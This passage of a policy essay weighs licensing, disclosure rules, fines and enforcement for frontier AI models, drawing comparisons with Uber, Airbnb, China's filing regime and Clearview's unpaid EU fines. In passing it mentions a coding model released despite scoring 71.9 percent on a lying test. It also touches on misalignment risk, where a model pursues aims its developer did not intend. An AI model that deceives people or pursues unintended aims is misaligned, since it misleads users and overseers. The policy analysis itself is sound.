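Two weeks after that, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners, at the government's request. It got clearance for a broad release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies that don't cooperate.

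No city ever acted this quickly against Uber. Anthropic's customers use its models through computers that it or its partners control, so one order could stop the service, while police had to find Uber drivers one by one. But applicants for an ordinary licence can find out what they must do to get it. The administration finalised its framework for frontier models in August without publishing it, and advisers to the companies told Politico they were afraid to press for clarity. Companies in that position have more reason to stay on good terms with officials than to make their models safer. The think tank warns that a president could use the system to favour allies, which is close to what Koopman and colleagues fear from any licensing office.

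In September six developers signed a White House accord promising internal controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. In early December the companies agreed that by 31 December each would set up a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

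*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in the House and Senate that would go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a new form of the 2023 proposal, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the commerce secretary block a release, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would license the auditors instead of the developers, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026). None of the three would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft from September would have overridden them in return for a federal power to block unsafe models.

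California chose disclosure over licensing in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, arguing that nobody yet has enough evidence to write good detailed rules. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) had made a similar case for incident reports and audits, which let officials learn about risks without building a large new agency.

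Illinois has come closest to requiring a licence by law. From January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The European Union doesn't license general-purpose models either. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once the computing used in training passes a set threshold. The developer must also assess the model's risks and report serious incidents, but it may release the model without approval. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. London had a similar power over Uber, but it could wait for a licence to expire, whereas the Commission has to act on its own initiative.

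### China's filing rule

China comes much closer to a licensing system. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that includes almost any chatbot. The provider must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. This works as a licence, although officials call it a filing, because the provider can't lawfully open to the public until they accept it. Companies that use a model only internally are exempt.

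A provider applies to the provincial office of the administration, which tests the service before passing the file to Beijing. The application includes the provider's own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The technical standard published in 2024 requires at least 10,000 entries in the keyword list and at least 2,000 in the main question bank. In sample tests, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer, so a developer can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

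The first category of risk in the standard is content that offends "core socialist values". The filing therefore mainly tests whether the provider can control what its chatbot says, and is little evidence of whether a model could help somebody attack a power grid. It does show that a state can require permission in advance without stopping an industry, since the administration had listed 346 filed services by March 2025. An app that only connects to a model already on the list can use a shorter registration.

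App stores do much of the enforcement. In the weeks before the measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store and told developers that such apps needed a permit. The large Chinese stores ask for filing papers before they list an AI app, and a service built on a filed model must display the model's name and filing number. App stores are gatekeepers, meaning that providers need them to reach customers. They also have business in China to protect, so officials can pressure them even when an app's developer is abroad.

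Fines matter little under the measures. A draft included fines of up to ¥100,000 (about $14,000), but the final version dropped them and relies on penalties in other laws and on orders to suspend the service. App stores instead remove unfiled apps.

Less is known about the services that stay unfiled. They were one target of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI. In its first phase, the administration dealt with more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and other AI products, but it didn't say how many of these were missing a filing. Unfiled services can avoid app stores by running as websites, and some people resell access to foreign models that China blocks. The transport ministry can calculate the share of ride-hailing orders with a licensed driver because platforms send it every order. Nobody publishes a similar figure for chatbots, so we don't know whether the unfiled share is large or small.

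### Maximum fines and the value of an early release

Maximum fines for AI developers vary widely in the West. California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, applies from 1 January 2027 and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them began a year later. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

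Legislators cut both American penalties before the final versions became law. Amendments to SB 53 reduced its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York's act also started with a maximum of $10 million, which appears in the superseded text in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026). SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped the penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent after that, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

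Suppose a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's annual rate in early 2026, skips a required safety test, releases a model two weeks sooner and earns an extra $1 million a day, or $14 million in total. For the vetoed bill, assume that the company spent $500 million on computing for the model. Under Becker's condition, the company should wait only if its chance of paying the fine is higher than the figure in the last column.

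| Law | Maximum fine for a first violation | Time to earn it | Chance of paying above which waiting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 or RAISE Act | $1 million | 26 minutes | None, since even a certain fine is 7 percent of the gain |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $50 million | 22 hours | 28 percent |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 11 days | 2.3 percent |

Suppose an AI developer gained $14 million by releasing a model two weeks early. The figure is invented, and a real gain could be far larger if the early release won customers who stayed for years. A state that can fine the company up to $1 million per violation could count several violations in one release, but it would need more than 14 to wipe out this gain. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day. Over two weeks, the penalty for one violation could reach $14 million, which would deter the company only if it was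 certain to pay.

The EU's maximum penalty looks strong by comparison, but the Commission has had the power to impose it for only four months. Nobody knows yet how close to the maximum its penalties will be.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach of SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level, including some against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards.

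OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said these safeguards were meant to apply only when a model could also act by itself over long periods, an ability it conceded it had no robust way to measure. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, adds that two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, read the framework and found no ambiguity. California doesn't seem to have announced any action.

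Uber also kept operating while it disputed a rule's meaning, but a city had written that rule. OpenAI itself wrote the sentence it calls ambiguous, and no independent body could settle its meaning before the release. If the attorney general sued and won on this one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $1 million. Gallagher compares this with the company's valuation of $730 billion.

The law also rewards companies that promise little, because a developer can't breach a commitment it never made. Gallagher says Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework for SB 53 just before the law took effect, while its more detailed safety policy stayed voluntary. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the thinner document would probably pass the company. The same problem could arise with the auditors promised for December, unless someone outside the companies decides what they check.

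Gallagher prefers the model used in financial accounting, where an expert private body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed standards is a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to write good ones. Both could be right if technical experts who didn't work for the developers wrote the standards.

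### Clearview's unpaid fines

Even a large fine works only if someone can be made to pay it. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from sites such as Facebook to build a face-recognition tool. American police had used it for nearly a million searches by 2023, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*.

European privacy regulators found that Clearview's database broke EU law because it included Europeans who had never agreed to be in it. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had ignored its order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to about €96 million. Clearview says that EU law doesn't apply to it because it has no office or customers there, and it isn't known to have paid any of the fines. In Becker's terms, the probability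 of punishment (p) is close to zero, so raising the fine (F) does little to deter the company.

The Dutch regulator also warned that Dutch organisations using Clearview would themselves face heavy fines. The threat of fines can keep the product out of the Netherlands, but it does little for Dutch people whose faces are in a database that police in Florida search. The regulator said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, which might matter to directors who want to travel to Europe.

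In the United States, people brought a case against Clearview under an Illinois law that lets individuals sue over their biometric data, and under other states' privacy laws. It ended in a settlement worth about $50 million. Clearview couldn't pay in cash, so the people in its database received a claim on a share of the company's value. Unlike European regulators, American courts could reach the company's assets.

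The EU has partly learned from this. Under the AI Act, a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there, with an exception for some open models. This gives officials someone to contact, but a company willing to ignore €96 million in fines might also ignore this rule. The big American developers, however, have European offices, staff and paying customers to lose.

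### Where AI developers resemble Uber and Airbnb

Competition has led some AI developers to loosen their own safety rules, much as Lyft's private cars led Uber to stop relying on licensed limousines. Anthropic's policy had committed it to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds, but the company removed that commitment in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said the old version had put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities.

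xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a certain test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the rule didn't apply to coding models. The rule was voluntary, so xAI broke no licensing law. But the episode fits Edelman's argument that firms can't keep a costly rule that their rivals ignore, and it helps explain why some executives now want a rule that binds everyone.

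AI developers have many users, as Uber did, but may find it harder to mobilize them politically. In a University of Pennsylvania survey from March 2026, 17 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact and 42 percent a negative one, according to Tusk Ventures' *For AI, the Worm Has Turned*. People can use a chatbot every day and still want the government to restrain its maker. Uber's passengers mostly compared it with taxis they disliked, while many people worry that AI will take their jobs. The developers therefore look more like the scooter companies, whose fast growth didn't protect them.

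### Where enforcement is easier

Officials would have far fewer AI developers to watch than short-term rental hosts. California, New York and Illinois apply their main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Only a few companies qualify so far, and none could escape notice as easily as someone renting out a spare flat. Hungary removed one ride-hailing company without automatic checks, and Washington withdrew two of Anthropic's models with a single order.

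Many of the developers' customers are businesses, which can check a supplier much more carefully than a passenger can check a driver. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, Peltz and Lawrence (2025) expect the law to affect New York companies through the questions they ask their AI suppliers, although it doesn't regulate most of these companies directly. A buyer may refuse to sign until the developer provides an audit report, and losing a large contract could cost the developer far more than $1 million.

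Insurers could add to this pressure. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude claims over generative AI from ordinary liability policies. A business without cover has a reason to choose its AI supplier carefully, and an insurer that offers cover can ask for evidence of testing first. Insurers also buy AI themselves. Tusk Ventures reports that 24 states have adopted model rules on how insurers document, test and oversee the AI they use, including systems from outside suppliers, so insurers in those states have a legal duty to ask their suppliers about these systems.

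But business customers mostly protect themselves. A bank will ask whether a model leaks its data or makes mistakes with its accounts. It has little reason to ask whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon, because the bank wouldn't bear that harm, just as an Uber passenger doesn't bear the cost of an uninsured crash. Customers may therefore demand proof of reliability but not of the safety tests that matter most to everyone else.

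### Where enforcement is harder

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. Airbnb could delete its unregistered listings because they existed only on its site, but a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model can't take down the copies other people have made. Officials could still order the sites that distribute the model and the cloud companies that run it to drop it, which would stop most casual users but not determined ones. So for these models, a check before release does much more good than any penalty afterwards.

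The supplier may also be in another country. Uber needed cars in Budapest, where Hungary had jurisdiction, but a Chinese company such as DeepSeek can release a model that Californians use without employing anyone in California. SB 53 covers models deployed in the state wherever the developer is based, but California's attorney general would have the same trouble collecting fines as the Dutch regulator has had with Clearview. Strict rules on domestic developers could then push some users towards untested foreign models. China blocks foreign services, which few democracies would copy.

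The harms that worry legislators most are severe, but too rare for customers to judge the risk from experience. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Suppose that skipping a test raises the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 1,000. The average harm is $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum fine, yet 999 times out of 1,000 the skipped test causes no disaster and the model gets good reviews. Ratings could identify a bad Uber driver after a few hundred trips because the driver kept making the same mistakes. An AI developer might release only a few major models a year, so a clean record is weak evidence that it is careful.

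The damage from a large enough disaster would also exceed what any company could pay. Compulsory insurance solved a smaller version of this problem for ride-hailing, but no insurer could promise to cover every loss from a catastrophic AI failure. The case for checking in advance is therefore stronger for the most capable AI models than it was for taxis, and EU law allows such checks where a later inspection would come too late. But it is hard to know what to check, as OpenAI's lack of a test for long-range autonomy shows.

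### Cheaper compliance

When a rule is cheaper to obey, a company saves less by breaking it, so a smaller fine will deter it. O'Keefe and Frazier argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI will soon do much of the work of complying. It could run safety tests on other AI systems, write the transparency reports that laws require, and detect and report incidents. The savings could be large. One estimate they cite puts regulatory tasks at 1.34 percent of an average firm's labour costs, and California expected companies to spend about $55 billion on initial compliance with its 2018 privacy law.

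Two authors who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI have jointly proposed "automatability triggers", under which a law would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. This would partly address the objection that licensing favours big companies, because a start-up could buy compliance software instead of hiring a legal department.

They accept that automation would leave some costs in place. In the two-firm example, software could file the paperwork for insurance and inspections, but the firm would still have to pay the insurer. In the early-release example, the $14 million came from selling the model sooner, so automation would reduce the gain only if it also made the tests faster, and it can't run a test that nobody has designed. If a trigger delays a rule until the cost of complying is low enough, a dangerous model could arrive before the rule takes effect.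 And if a developer's own AI checks its new model, somebody else still has to check that AI's work.

### Advice from a veteran of Uber's campaigns

Bradley Tusk, who helped Uber defeat New York's proposed cap, now runs a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups in heavily regulated markets. The firm advises AI companies to do nearly the opposite of what Uber did. It expects the rules to get stricter, calls the current environment "probably the most permissive it will ever be", and doubts that campaign donations and attack ads will be enough to stop new laws. It tells founders to propose regulations that their product already meets, "ideally only your product, creating a regulatory moat".

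Tusk has an interest in this, since a moat around a company his firm has invested in would make the investment more valuable, and the article also advertises his skill with regulators. The article is still useful evidence for the fear, shared by Wheeler and by Kapoor and Narayanan, that established companies will use licensing to keep others out, because in it an investor openly recommends doing so. A rule that a developer supports can still be a good one, since a careful company will favour standards that careful companies can meet. A legislator who receives such a proposal can ask which of the company's competitors could meet the proposed standard, what it would cost them, and what harm it would prevent.
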